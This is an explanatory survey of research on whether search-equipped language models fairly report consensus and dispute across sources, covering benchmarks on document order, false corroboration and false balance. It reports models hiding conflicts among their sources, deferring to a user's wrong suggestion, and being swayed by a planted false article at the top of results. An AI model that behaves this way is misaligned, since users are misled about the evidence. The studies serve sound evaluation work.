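# Can language models estimate consensus and dispute across many sources?

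## What estimating consensus from many documents involves

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should follow the text in its input. Without a search tool, it answers from what it learned in training. With one, it can also draw on web pages that software fetches and adds to its input. Those pages often disagree. Estimating consensus and dispute means working out how far the sources agree, where they disagree and how much weight each deserves, then reporting this to the user.

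### From a query to an answer with citations

The process starts with a query, the words sent to a search engine. The engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and usually a snippet, a few lines from the page. Older ranking methods score a page by how often the query's words occur in it and by which other pages link to it. Newer ones compare numerical representations of meaning. These scores measure how well a page fits the query and how well connected it is, so the top ten results may not be a fair sample of informed opinion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that classical search ended with the ranked list, and the user had to read the pages and reconcile them.

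A language model can read the documents in place of a person. In the simplest arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, the software runs one search and copies the top results into the model's input, and the model writes one answer. If that search misses the most important study on the question, no later step will retrieve it.

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and then answers. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes its reasoning about what information is still missing, then writes a query. The search software returns passages, which are added to the input, and the model reasons again over the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another query. In OpenAI's version, the model can search, open a page or look for something within a page.

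How much an agent reads depends on the product and the question. Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool* gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), an audit of four assistants, found 6 to 20 sources per chat, depending on the assistant. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its "deep research" mode, meant for long investigations, often uses hundreds of sources.

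Some design choices in these tools can affect how they estimate agreement and dispute. Anthropic lists established facts and the fundamentals of science among the things its model Claude answers without searching. Claude therefore treats such a question as settled based on its prior belief, meaning the answer it gives before it sees any sources. Newer versions of the same tool let Claude write code that filters the search results before they reach its input. This saves money, but a passage that the filter removes cannot influence the answer. According to OpenAI, a model often consults more pages than it cites. Developers can request the full list, but a reader who sees only the citations cannot tell how many of the consulted pages supported each side.

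### Ten documents about one treatment

Suppose a user asks whether a treatment works, and the agent retrieves ten documents. The answer is yes in seven and no in three. Four of the seven repeat the same press release, and one of the three reports a large trial.

An accurate count of the pages is seven to three in favour, but it may misrepresent the evidence. Anyone who knew about the press release would want to count again, and anyone who knew about the trial would want to give it more weight than a web page that merely mentions the treatment. How far these corrections should change the answer depends on facts that the bare description of the pages leaves out, such as how well the researchers ran the trial and whether the other pages in favour have any evidence of their own.

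### Majority, consensus and truth

A user who asks about the treatment could want to know the majority position, the consensus, or the truth. The majority position is the answer that most of the retrieved documents give. The consensus is the answer that informed, independent sources largely share. A source is independent if its claim rests on its own evidence and isn't copied from another source in the set. The truth is whether the treatment works.

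The popular view of what causes stomach ulcers, the medical consensus and the truth probably all differed in 1985. According to *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment*, an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the accepted causes early in the twentieth century were stress and diet. Later doctors blamed stomach acid, and drugs that neutralise or block acid became the standard treatment. In 1982 the Australian physicians Robin Warren and Barry Marshall linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, but the profession was slow to believe them. If someone had gathered ten popular articles on the cause of ulcers in 1985, most would probably have blamed stress, since nearly 90 percent of American sufferers in one survey still did in 1995. This is an educated guess, because the survey covered patients and not articles. The medical consensus in 1985 was that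 acid caused ulcers, although the bacterium caused most of them.

The gaps closed at different speeds. In 1994 a conference at the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the bacterium and ulcers were strongly associated and recommended antibiotics for infected patients, which brought official expert opinion into line with the truth. A year later, about 75 percent of ulcer patients were still getting mainly acid-suppressing drugs, and 5 percent were getting antibiotics. An agent that counted pages in 1995 could easily have returned an answer that the best-informed sources no longer supported.

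Consensus can be wrong for longer than that, and an agent can still report it correctly. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n, and mathematicians spent decades trying to find the smallest possible exponent. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) gave the goal as two. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that the best methods had reached about 2.371 by 2024 and that many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is 9/4. An agent that had answered "probably 2, according to most specialists" a few months earlier would have reported the specialists' view correctly, even though that view was wrong. An agent that counts pages today will probably still find the old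 expectation in most of them, because few people correct old articles.

Most users who ask a medical question presumably want the consensus, because it is usually the best available guide to the truth. Someone studying what the public reads might instead want the majority view among the sources. Answers seldom make clear which of these they are giving. "Most sources agree that the treatment works" can mean seven pages out of ten or most of the people who have studied the question, and readers will tend to assume the second, stronger meaning.

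### The steps of the task

Answering a question with a fair account of the sources takes several distinct operations. A model may combine them in one pass of reasoning, but each can fail separately, and each failure affects the answer differently.

| Step | What it requires | What a user might see if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding documents that cover the main positions | A confident answer with no sign that a large trial exists, because no query reached it |
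| Sort positions | Establishing which answer, if any, each document gives to the question | A citation to the trial in support of the claim that the trial contradicts |
| Count independent sources | Tracing which documents rest on their own evidence | "Several outlets report that it works", with links to four copies of one press release |
| Weigh quality | Giving more weight to sources whose methods and track record make their claims likelier to be true | One sentence for the trial and one for a blog post, in the same tone |
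| Form a probability | Turning the weighted evidence into a degree of belief | "Almost certainly", from a model whose "almost certainly" proves wrong a third of the time (a failure of calibration) |
| Report | Stating the conclusion and the remaining dispute at their proper strength | "The treatment works", where the evidence covers only adults with mild disease |

A document's position here is the answer it gives to the query, such as yes, no or a particular figure. Many documents that match a query don't take a position. For example, *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a dataset paper by Arie Cattan and colleagues, includes the query "Where do peaches come from?" Some of the results trace the fruit to China, and others recommend a farm in California. The farm pages match the words of the query, but they aren't evidence that peaches originated somewhere other than China.

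The same dataset suggests that estimating consensus takes more than screening out bad pages. It holds 458 queries with an average of 9.2 search results each. Annotators marked 161 queries as free of conflict and attributed the conflict to misinformation in only 5, probably because search engines already rank such pages low. The researchers chose their queries deliberately, so these counts do not measure how often ordinary searches return conflicting results. Still, they suggest that most of the disagreement an agent meets is between pages that no spam filter would catch.

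Errors in searching also carry forward. If the search misses the trial, even perfect weighing of the other nine documents will not recover it. To find out which step is at fault, researchers often use supplied evidence, a test condition in which they put all the documents in the model's input so that it doesn't have to search. Phanse, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MSRS*, tested both searching and combining on questions whose answers were scattered across story chapters or meeting transcripts. On the stories, replacing a keyword search with a neural one raised the share of relevant documents among the top eight from 21 to 51 percent, and one of their two scores for the resulting summaries rose from 38.5 to 49.1. Combining the material remained hard even when they gave the models exactly the right documents, although models that reason at length before answering did clearly better. Their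 documents mostly complemented one another, so the tests involved little of the sorting and weighing that contradictory documents require.

### False agreement and false balance

An answer can present sources as agreeing when they don't, which is false agreement, or present a settled matter as open, which is false balance. With the ten documents, false agreement might be a plain "yes, it works" with three links, all to pages in favour. False balance might be "experts remain divided", if the trial was decisive and nobody who had read it was still in doubt. The same sentence would be fair if the trial had serious flaws and good studies contradicted it.

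The best figures on false agreement in a working product come from Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They took 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had already passed an automatic check for correctness, and examined whether the cited evidence supported them. Their procedure runs a series of checks and stops at the first failure. It checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, then whether at least two sources support the claim, whether those sources are independent, whether the answer acknowledges any conflict among the documents, and finally how the answer handles the agreement or conflict.

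In 85 of the 256 answers (33.2 percent), the cited pages traced back to too few independent origins, like the four press-release pages. Zhao and colleagues call this false corroboration. It overstates agreement but does not necessarily hide a dissenting source. In another 32 answers (12.5 percent), the retrieved documents conflicted and the answer did not mention it, which is false agreement in the strict sense. The 12.5 percent is probably too low, because the check stops at the first failure and 112 answers failed before reaching the test for missed conflicts. The 32 answers are 22 percent of the 144 that reached it.

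All of these answers were correct, but a correct answer can still misuse its sources. One of the paper's illustrations shows four answers that all give the year 1945. One cites two independent sources, one cites three copies of the same source, one ignores a document that disagrees, and one cites the disagreeing document as support. A test that checks only the year gives all four full marks. The sample is limited to one service and to questions with a single checkable answer. The rate could be quite different on a contested medical question, where no automatic check can filter out the wrong answers first.

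The evidence on false balance is thinner. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions prone to misinformation to five popular chatbots, and two experts rated the 250 responses. HealthDay (2026) reports that the experts judged 49.6 percent problematic, including 19.6 percent highly problematic. According to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, one recurring fault was hedging that gave scientific and unscientific claims equal weight. The 49.6 percent covers every kind of fault, so it is not a rate of false balance. The chatbots tested are also several generations old.

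By contrast, a later experiment, *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), found that three open models did not shift towards false balance when users voiced doubt about climate change, vaccines or evolution. Scores for false balance stayed near the bottom of the scale, and the Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often when the user was sceptical. But the pressure in this experiment came from the user's stated opinion, so the results do not show whether a model would also avoid false balance when three of the ten pages in its input argue against the consensus.

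False agreement and false balance are hard to fix together because the obvious fix for each encourages the other. Telling a model always to mention opposing views will reveal more real disputes, but it will also give a paragraph to the last few dissenters on a settled question. Telling it to commit to the best-supported answer has the reverse effect. A low rate of one error therefore means little without the rate of the other, since a model could avoid false agreement entirely by hedging on everything, or false balance by never hedging.

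## How a test decides what the right answer is

To measure false agreement or false balance, researchers must first decide how far the sources really agree. This gives them a reference answer, which they treat as correct when they score a model. Researchers obtain reference answers in several ways, and a model can do well by one and badly by another, just as a doctor in 1985 could have agreed with the medical consensus on ulcers and been wrong.

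### Five kinds of reference answer

| Reference answer | What it controls | What it leaves out | Could a model answer from memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts of an invented world | The truth, and which side each document supports | Real authors, reputations and long, messy pages | Hardly, since the names and facts are new |
| An entry in an expert-curated database | The verdict, which reflects more than one paper | Most questions that specialists still dispute | Yes, unless researchers remove the claims that models already know |
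| The conclusion of a systematic review | The set of studies, if the model receives the same ones | Searching for studies and screening them | Yes, if the review came out before the model's training ended |
| A withheld experimental result | The outcome, which comes from a measurement and not from opinion | What specialists believe | Possibly, if the data are public |
| The majority of retrieved pages | The number of pages on each side | Whether the pages are right | Yes, if the same view dominated the training data |

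Researchers have the most control over the right answer when they invent the facts. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote a program that fills sentence templates with fictional names and dates. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) extends the idea to a miniature internet with one planted false article. One of Xiao and Yu's questions is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown and two name Maren Morrow, and the program set Ashdown as the correct answer. In one trial, an agent used all three of its allowed tool calls to search once and open one document on each side, then replied that the sources conflicted. The reply fairly described what the agent had read, but it could not be scored as correct.

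For real questions, researchers can take the right answer from specialists. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 claims from five expert databases, including one that records which reported planets astronomers have confirmed or refuted. The databases don't label claims in this form, so the researchers derived the labels by rule. For example, they accepted a claim about gene regulation if at least five papers agreed on the direction of the effect, and rejected it if every sentence the curators recorded denied it. This excludes claims with a mixed record, which are the ones on which an agent would most need to weigh the sources. Models can also answer some claims from memory, without searching, and the researchers removed these from three of the five sets. On one of the other two, about interactions between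 proteins, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 63 percent of the labels without searching and abstained on 26 percent, so it was right on about 85 percent of the claims it answered.

In a systematic review, specialists collect the research on a question, judge its quality and combine the results. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave models the same studies that the reviewers had used. They took the reviews from Cochrane, an international non-profit that specialises in them, and kept only those with 12 or fewer references, which excludes the largest bodies of evidence. Someone must also turn each review's conclusion into a question with a short answer. Polzak and colleagues used human annotators for this. For a test in *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025), GPT-4o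 wrote the questions, options and answers, so anything the model misread would become the official answer.

Agreement with a review is a stricter standard than support from the documents. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, asked people with medical training to compare GPT-3's syntheses with the conclusions of 50 Cochrane reviews. They judged most of the syntheses to be supported by the material GPT-3 was given, yet more than half disagreed with the reviewers' conclusion. GPT-3 reported a benefit from the treatment more often than the reviewers did. Ten of the 50 reviews came out after the model, so they help test whether it was recalling conclusions from its training data. Shaib and colleagues saw no clear difference in performance on those ten, but that is too few reviews to rule one out.

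A test can use a withheld experimental result as the right answer, so that the label doesn't depend on expert judgement. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models the results of related biology experiments and asked how likely a hidden result was to support a hypothesis. They also asked the question without any evidence, which measures the model's prior belief. Using a withheld result comes closest to testing for truth, although a single experiment with a fixed cut-off between "supported" and "not supported" can mislead.

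The majority view among retrieved pages is the easiest standard to obtain, but also the hardest to defend. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, ran two Google searches per question, one for a statement and one for its denial, and kept only questions with at least one page on each side. The pages split almost evenly, averaging 4.54 for yes and 4.67 for no. The search method probably explains much of that balance and could make a settled question look open. Naphade used the majority to describe the models' behavior, not to grade it, and even that description is ambiguous. Llama-3.1-70B sided with the majority on 69 percent of questions, but much of that agreement may have come from memory, because its average probability of "yes" was 68.1 percent before it saw any pages and 68.8 percent afterwards.

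### Film reviews and clinical trials

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) stated the problem early and unusually clearly in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* Developers had mostly scored summaries by how many words and phrases they shared with a human-written one. A summary can share most of its words with the human version and still reverse the balance of opinion, so DeYoung and colleagues measured that balance directly.

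They used two collections. One held 9,095 films with about 244,000 reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, where a staff member writes a short critics' consensus for each film. The other held roughly 2,600 Cochrane reviews, which together cover 16,500 clinical trials. In both, they treated the right answer as a weighted average of what the documents report:

z = (1/n) × (α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ)

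Here n is the number of documents, zⱼ is what document j reports and αⱼ is its weight. For films, every weight is one, and zⱼ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, so 20 positive reviews out of 25 give 0.8. For trials, the Cochrane reviewers had already pooled the results statistically, and DeYoung and colleagues recorded only whether the pooled effect was significant (p < 0.05). That label is crude because "not significant" covers both treatments that large trials have shown to be useless and treatments that nobody has tested on enough patients.

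The summaries are prose, so the researchers needed software to extract a comparable value from them. For films, they trained BERT, a small language model, to score sentiment. Its scores for the human-written consensus texts had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of positive reviews, where 1 would be a perfect match. For medicine, they used RobotReviewer, a program that predicts whether a text reports a significant effect. Its predictions for the human-written summaries matched the pooled result 68.6 percent of the time. However, only 31.4 percent of the reviews in the development set reported a significant effect, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right just as often on that set. The film results are therefore more reliable.

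On films, the fourteen smaller systems reached correlations between 0.44 and 0.79, below the human writers. GPT-4 reached 0.90, but its summaries were about four times as long as the human ones, which may have made their sentiment easier to score. All of these models are older, and most are tiny by today's standards, so the figures are a less useful guide to current systems than the test's design.

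### Order should not matter, and balance should

DeYoung and colleagues wanted any system that combines documents to change its answer when the balance of evidence changes, but not when only the order of the documents changes.

Suppose a model reads the same ten documents about a treatment three times, in a random order each time, and estimates the chance that the treatment works at 71, 70 and 69 percent. These differences are too small to matter. A second model gives 88, 70 and 52 percent. Both models average 70, so a test that compared only averages would rate them equal, but the second model's users could get any answer from "very likely" to "a toss-up" depending on how a search engine ranked the pages.

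A test of balance might start with a film that has six positive reviews and four negative ones, so 60 percent are positive. Deleting three of the positive reviews lowers the share to three in seven, or 43 percent. A summary that follows its inputs should become 17 points less favourable. If its sentiment falls only from 60 to 57, it reflects less than a fifth of the change.

A program can easily pass either check alone. One that always writes "critics disagree" gives the same answer when the reviews are shuffled, and one that repeats the last review it read will respond to many changes in the inputs. Some deletions should barely change a good answer, such as removing three of the four press-release copies from the ten documents about a treatment.

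To test whether the order of the inputs affects the summary, DeYoung and colleagues shuffled each set of inputs 100 times. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only ten shuffles on each of 100 sets. The sentiment of the film summaries varied widely for most systems, and some medical summaries switched between reporting a significant effect and reporting none. GPT-4 was among the most consistent systems, as was QT, which ignores input order by design.

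To test balance, the researchers took films with mixed reviews and deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10 percent until none were left, then did the same with the negative ones. Most systems under-reacted: they tended to keep one verdict until the mix had changed a great deal, then jump to the opposite one. GPT-4's correlation dropped from 0.90 to 0.68, which took it from first place to ninth of fifteen. In the medical collection, the researchers removed trials from 139 reviews with conflicting evidence so that the pooled result should flip, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64 to 53 percent.

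DeYoung and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, and one of their guesses was memorised summaries. This is plausible for GPT-4, because their prompt named the film. A model that remembers how critics received a famous flop can write the right consensus without combining any reviews, but that memory doesn't help once someone has deleted half of them. If memorisation is the cause, changing the mix of reviews also tests for memorised answers, and it works on real documents.

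Their remedy was to have each system write five different summaries. Separate software estimated what the answer should be, from the share of positive reviews or a majority vote of the trials, and chose a summary that matched. If no medical summary matched, the system abstained. For PRIMERA, a model built for summarising several documents, the film correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.88, higher than that of the human writers. Some of that gain is circular, because the same sentiment scorer both chose the summaries and scored them. Two of the researchers also compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which, and significantly preferred the selected ones, though they had drawn the pairs from cases where the two versions differed most. The larger limitation is that the remedy needs an estimate of the right answer before it can choose, and a majority vote of trials counts a study of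 50 patients the same as a study of 5,000.

### Why one run is not enough

Ten documents can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, and a test that uses only one order gives one of a wide range of possible results. A fixed order can also bias the results systematically. If a test's designers always list the supporting documents first, a model that favours early documents will score too high on every question where the answer is yes, and adding more questions of that kind will not remove the error. If the designers randomise the order, the model's preference instead causes variation in the results, which they can see.

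*SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) is a test built around this idea. It covers six collections of tasks that involve several documents, such as summarising news reports or answering questions from Wikipedia pages. For each run, software randomly picks the questions, the wording of the instructions, the order of the documents, and the worked examples and their order. Lior and colleagues ran each of seven open models ten times. They reported each model's average score, the spread of its scores and the probability that it would beat the one ranked just below it.

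On one question-answering task, Llama 3-70B averaged 57.3 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the smaller Llama 3-8B averaged 49.4 with a standard deviation of 1.9. A single run would probably have ranked them correctly. On a task of linking mentions of the same event across news articles, the 70B model averaged 22.3 with a standard deviation of 3.4, and the 8B model averaged 21.9 with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a single run could easily have put the smaller model ahead.

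These spreads don't isolate the effect of document order, because SEAM varies five things at once and the models' output was partly random. Measuring order effects requires holding everything else fixed, as DeYoung and colleagues did with their inputs. The models SEAM tested are also old, and Lior and colleagues warned that some of the older collections may have leaked into the models' training data. Reporting a spread is still useful, but it takes ten times as much computing as a single run, and many tests skip it.

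### When another language model does the grading

Polzak and colleagues avoided the need for a grader by making models choose one of five fixed answers and checking for an exact match. The method is transparent, but a model that left out the answer field scored the same as one that drew the wrong medical conclusion. Free-form answers do need a grader, which today is usually another language model.

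In Xiao and Yu's set-up, the grader receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's full reply, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "no choice". A hedged answer that leans one way counts as a choice. A second model, from a different company than the tested model, reviews every "no choice" grade and every case where the first grader disagrees with a simple text-matching program. To validate the graders, the researchers built 330 replies with known correct grades. All seven candidate graders scored at least 96.7 percent, and six scored 100 percent. The text-matching program, which cannot return "no choice", scored 63.3 percent.

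Real replies are less clear-cut than constructed ones. Xiao and Yu had a model from another family audit an earlier batch of grades. The two graders agreed on 95.6 percent of cases, and neither marked a reply "correct" that the other marked "incorrect", so every disagreement must have involved "no choice". Graders are least reliable when a model reports that its sources conflict, which matters more in a test of consensus and dispute than in a test of plain facts.

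Mistakes can also occur before grading. Xiao and Yu found that their software had sent the grader only the first 2,000 characters of some replies. They regraded the 342 affected records out of 40,948, and 35 grades changed. Validating the grader could not have revealed this problem, because the fault was in the text it received.

In some tests, language models help create the reference answer. According to *ConflictScore* (2026), an earlier dataset called ConflictingQA used two models to label the side each web page took, and kept only examples on which they agreed. Naphade also required two models to agree, then checked 100 documents by hand and confirmed 99 percent of the labels. That result supports the labels on the pages that were kept, but the pages on which two models disagree are presumably the ambiguous ones, so removing them makes the collection easier to judge than the web. Requiring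 agreement also doesn't remove errors that both models make.

### What an abstention costs

A model abstains when it says that the evidence does not settle the question, or when it refuses to choose an answer. Most tests count abstaining as a failure, and this can determine which model scores highest.

Ai and colleagues asked two models, without a search tool, about 102 claims that an object is a planet orbiting a particular star. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the reference answer on 46 percent of them and abstained on 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it on 7 percent and abstained on 89 percent. Gemini wins by a wide margin on the usual score. Of the claims each model answered, Sonnet got about 64 percent right and Gemini about 47 percent. Sonnet answered only about eleven claims, so its 64 percent is very uncertain. Both figures are also artificially low because this was one of the sets from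 which the researchers removed claims that a model could answer from memory.

A more informative score gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and subtracts λ points for a wrong answer. Sonnet was wrong on 4 percent of the claims and Gemini on 51 percent, so their average scores are 0.07 − 0.04λ and 0.46 − 0.51λ. Sonnet scores higher when λ is above about 0.83, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good should prefer it. Someone generating ideas to check later might reasonably prefer Gemini.

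Ignoring abstentions also inflates a system's score. With DeYoung and colleagues' remedy, GPT-4 returned a medical summary in only 55 percent of cases, and 64 percent of those summaries were right. If abstentions count as errors, its accuracy drops to 35 percent.

The same problem affects measurements of bias. Xiao and Yu measured how much more often models gave the wrong answer when a document supporting it came first in the search results. GLM-5 had the smallest increase of the ten models, at 7.6 percentage points, but this does not show that it was the most robust. It did not choose an answer in 91 percent of the trials where the misleading document came first, and when it did choose, it was nearly always wrong.

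An abstention deserves credit if the evidence was inconclusive, but a test can give that credit only if its reference answers include that possibility. Ai and colleagues label every question "support" or "refute", so an abstention is never correct. Polzak and colleagues took their reference answers from the Cochrane reviewers' conclusions, and the five possible answers include "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". When one of those two is correct, a model that commits to a confident answer is marked wrong.

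## Whether the first search result decides the answer

A search agent sees sources in the order a search engine ranks them. That order affects which pages the agent opens, because it rarely opens them all, and may also affect how much it trusts each one. If either effect is strong, an answer about what the sources say could mostly reflect the top result. In three experiments from 2026, researchers controlled the search results and found that swapping two documents, or adding one false page, changed many answers. Chatbots searching the live web handled false stories better, but that test was small and did not control the ranking.

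### Swapping two documents on one results page

Xiao and Yu ran the cleanest test of whether the order of search results changes a model's answer. They used invented worlds, each containing 19 to 29 documents that were usually about 17 words long. The model could run a keyword search, which showed up to three results with a title and a nine-word snippet, and use a second tool to open one document in full. In this test, the first page of results always held one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one that was irrelevant. Ten models went through 200 worlds twice, once with the wrong document above the right one and once with the two swapped. Nothing else on the page changed, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the order.

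In these worlds, an answer is right only because three documents support it against two, and nothing else reliably marks the better documents. On the Stellenbrook question, the symposium's own bulletin gives the wrong name and a document called "Recollections of the Stellenbrook Symposium" gives the right one, so a careful reader might well prefer the wrong name.

The limit of three tool calls makes it harder to find the majority, because one search and one document from each side use all three. An agent would have to search again and count names in the snippets. So the experiment largely measures how a model chooses between the sides after reading one document from each. Xiao and Yu don't count declining to choose as a wrong answer.

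| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document came first | The same, with all five relevant documents supplied | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | none detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | none detected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (unreliable) | 0.0 | too many missing replies |
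| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21.5 |

Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. GLM-5 had the smallest increase of the nine, mainly because it seldom chose an answer at all. Fable 5 returned empty replies in 74 of its 400 trials. Depending on what those replies would have been, the effect of document order on Fable 5 could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points, so even its direction is uncertain.

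The order effect nearly vanished when models received the evidence instead of searching for it. Xiao and Yu put all five relevant documents into the model's input, with a chosen one first and the others shuffled, and only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect. But the models also had full texts instead of snippets, had no budget to manage, and could count three documents against two. The comparison therefore can't show which part of searching makes order matter.

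The measure could also miss an effect of document order on abstentions. With the documents supplied, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 141 correct answers out of 200 when a correct document came first and 125 when a wrong one did. It gave almost no wrong answers in either case, so the difference was in how often it abstained. GLM-5 shows the same pattern, with 73 correct answers against 60. Some of this may come from the shuffling, but order may have made these models abstain more often without making them answer wrongly. In other work, Naphade found that models favoured whichever supplied web pages came first.

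### Opening the other document

Xiao and Yu logged every document that the agents opened, which helps show where the errors arise. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials, and it never gave the wrong answer in those. It gave the wrong answer in 61 of the other 142 trials, or 43 percent. Across all 200 trials, it gave the wrong answer 30.5 percent of the time, compared with about 4.5 percent when the right document came first. This difference is the 26 points in the table.

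The 43 percent figure is a little too high. The software counted a reply as adopting the wrong answer if the grader had marked it incorrect and it contained the wrong person's full name. With a model's help, Xiao and Yu inspected a sample of replies and found eight from Opus that mentioned the name without choosing it. Removing these lowers the rate to 37 percent and the order effect to 23 points. Other miscounted replies may remain, since they inspected only a sample.

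Opening documents on both sides is not always enough for an agent to answer correctly, though Opus's figures might suggest it is. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened both sides, including a document supporting the right answer in 193 of 200 trials, but it gave the wrong answer in 69 percent of those 193. MiniMax M2.5 was wrong in 66 percent of 181 such trials. When these models had one document on each side, they usually agreed with the one at the top of the page.

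When two answers are equally supported, taking the top one is no worse than tossing a coin, but a reply that gives only that answer makes the sources appear to agree. Sol declined to choose in only about 8 percent of trials. Some of its other replies may have mentioned the disagreement, because the grader counts a hedged preference as a choice.

Opus's perfect record after opening a right document is also weaker evidence than it looks. Opus chose when to open one, so those 58 trials may have differed from the rest in other ways. It must also have often answered correctly without opening one. It abstained in only nine of the 200 trials, so in at least 72 of the other 142 it neither abstained nor adopted the wrong name. It probably relied on the search snippets, which often showed the right name.

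An agent's earlier searches can also influence its later ones. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu started agents with a made-up record of ten search steps that either followed a dead end or were irrelevant but just as long. Qwen3-Next moved on to a productive line of search in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant record and in 23.5 percent after the dead end. Seven other models also did so less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. A misleading top result could therefore affect later searches too, if the agent's next few queries follow it up.

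### When the user suggests the wrong answer

People often search with an answer already in mind. Xiao and Yu simulated this by adding to the question a line in which the user names the wrong person, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. The agents had eight tool calls in this test. Three documents supported each person, so counting them would not settle the question. The correct answer was the person supported by first-hand records from the time, while the documents for the wrong person were written later.

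Six of the nine models with usable results lost 15 to 43.5 points of accuracy, and the losses arose at different stages. The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. Luna's searches turned up at least one document for the right person in 76 percent of trials without a suggestion, but in only 20.5 percent with the wrong suggestion. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 percent, and a keyword search for a name returns documents about that person. It is hard to say whether Luna favoured the user's view or just copied the user's words. The loss in accuracy might be smaller with a search engine that matches meaning.

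Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the opposing documents but opened one in only 25.5 percent of trials, down from 58 percent. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened them nearly as often as before but were still more easily misled. Even after opening at least one opposing document, MiniMax adopted the user's wrong answer in 45 percent of trials. It gave that answer in 23 percent of comparable trials where the user had not suggested it.

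When the user suggested the right answer instead, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points. Some of the effect is therefore deference to the user, which raises or lowers accuracy depending on whether the user is right. A wrong suggestion did not detectably lower accuracy for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, though all three had been sensitive to the order of the results.

Xiao and Yu tested whether telling the agent to look at the other side would help. They tried two such instructions on six models that had received the wrong suggestion. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

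| Model | Told to search for evidence against its leading answer | Told to open a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to seek opposing evidence worked well for four models. Sol regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost, which makes sense because its problem was that it never found the evidence. GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening hardly any more opposing documents than before, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. But MiniMax opened more opposing documents and became less accurate. A developer who adds such an instruction would therefore need to check the agent's answers as well as which documents it opened. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory,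 and they did not try the instructions on the test of result order.

### One false article at the top of the page

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) gave agents far more to read and allowed them up to 100 rounds of searching and reading, with ten results per search. The researchers used GPT-5 to write four miniature internets with 15,476 articles, averaging about 600 words each, on 77 websites. They gave 43 percent of the sites low credibility. To keep agents from answering from memory, they dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without tools in at least two of four attempts. They then ran six models ten times on each of the remaining 587 questions, with and without a false article at the top of the first results page.

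One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles on different sites give the correct answer, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and cites a compliance review that doesn't exist. It also says the "much-cited" lower figure comes from an abandoned draft. An agent that reads the false article first therefore sees an explanation of why the lower figure is wrong before it reads the accurate articles.

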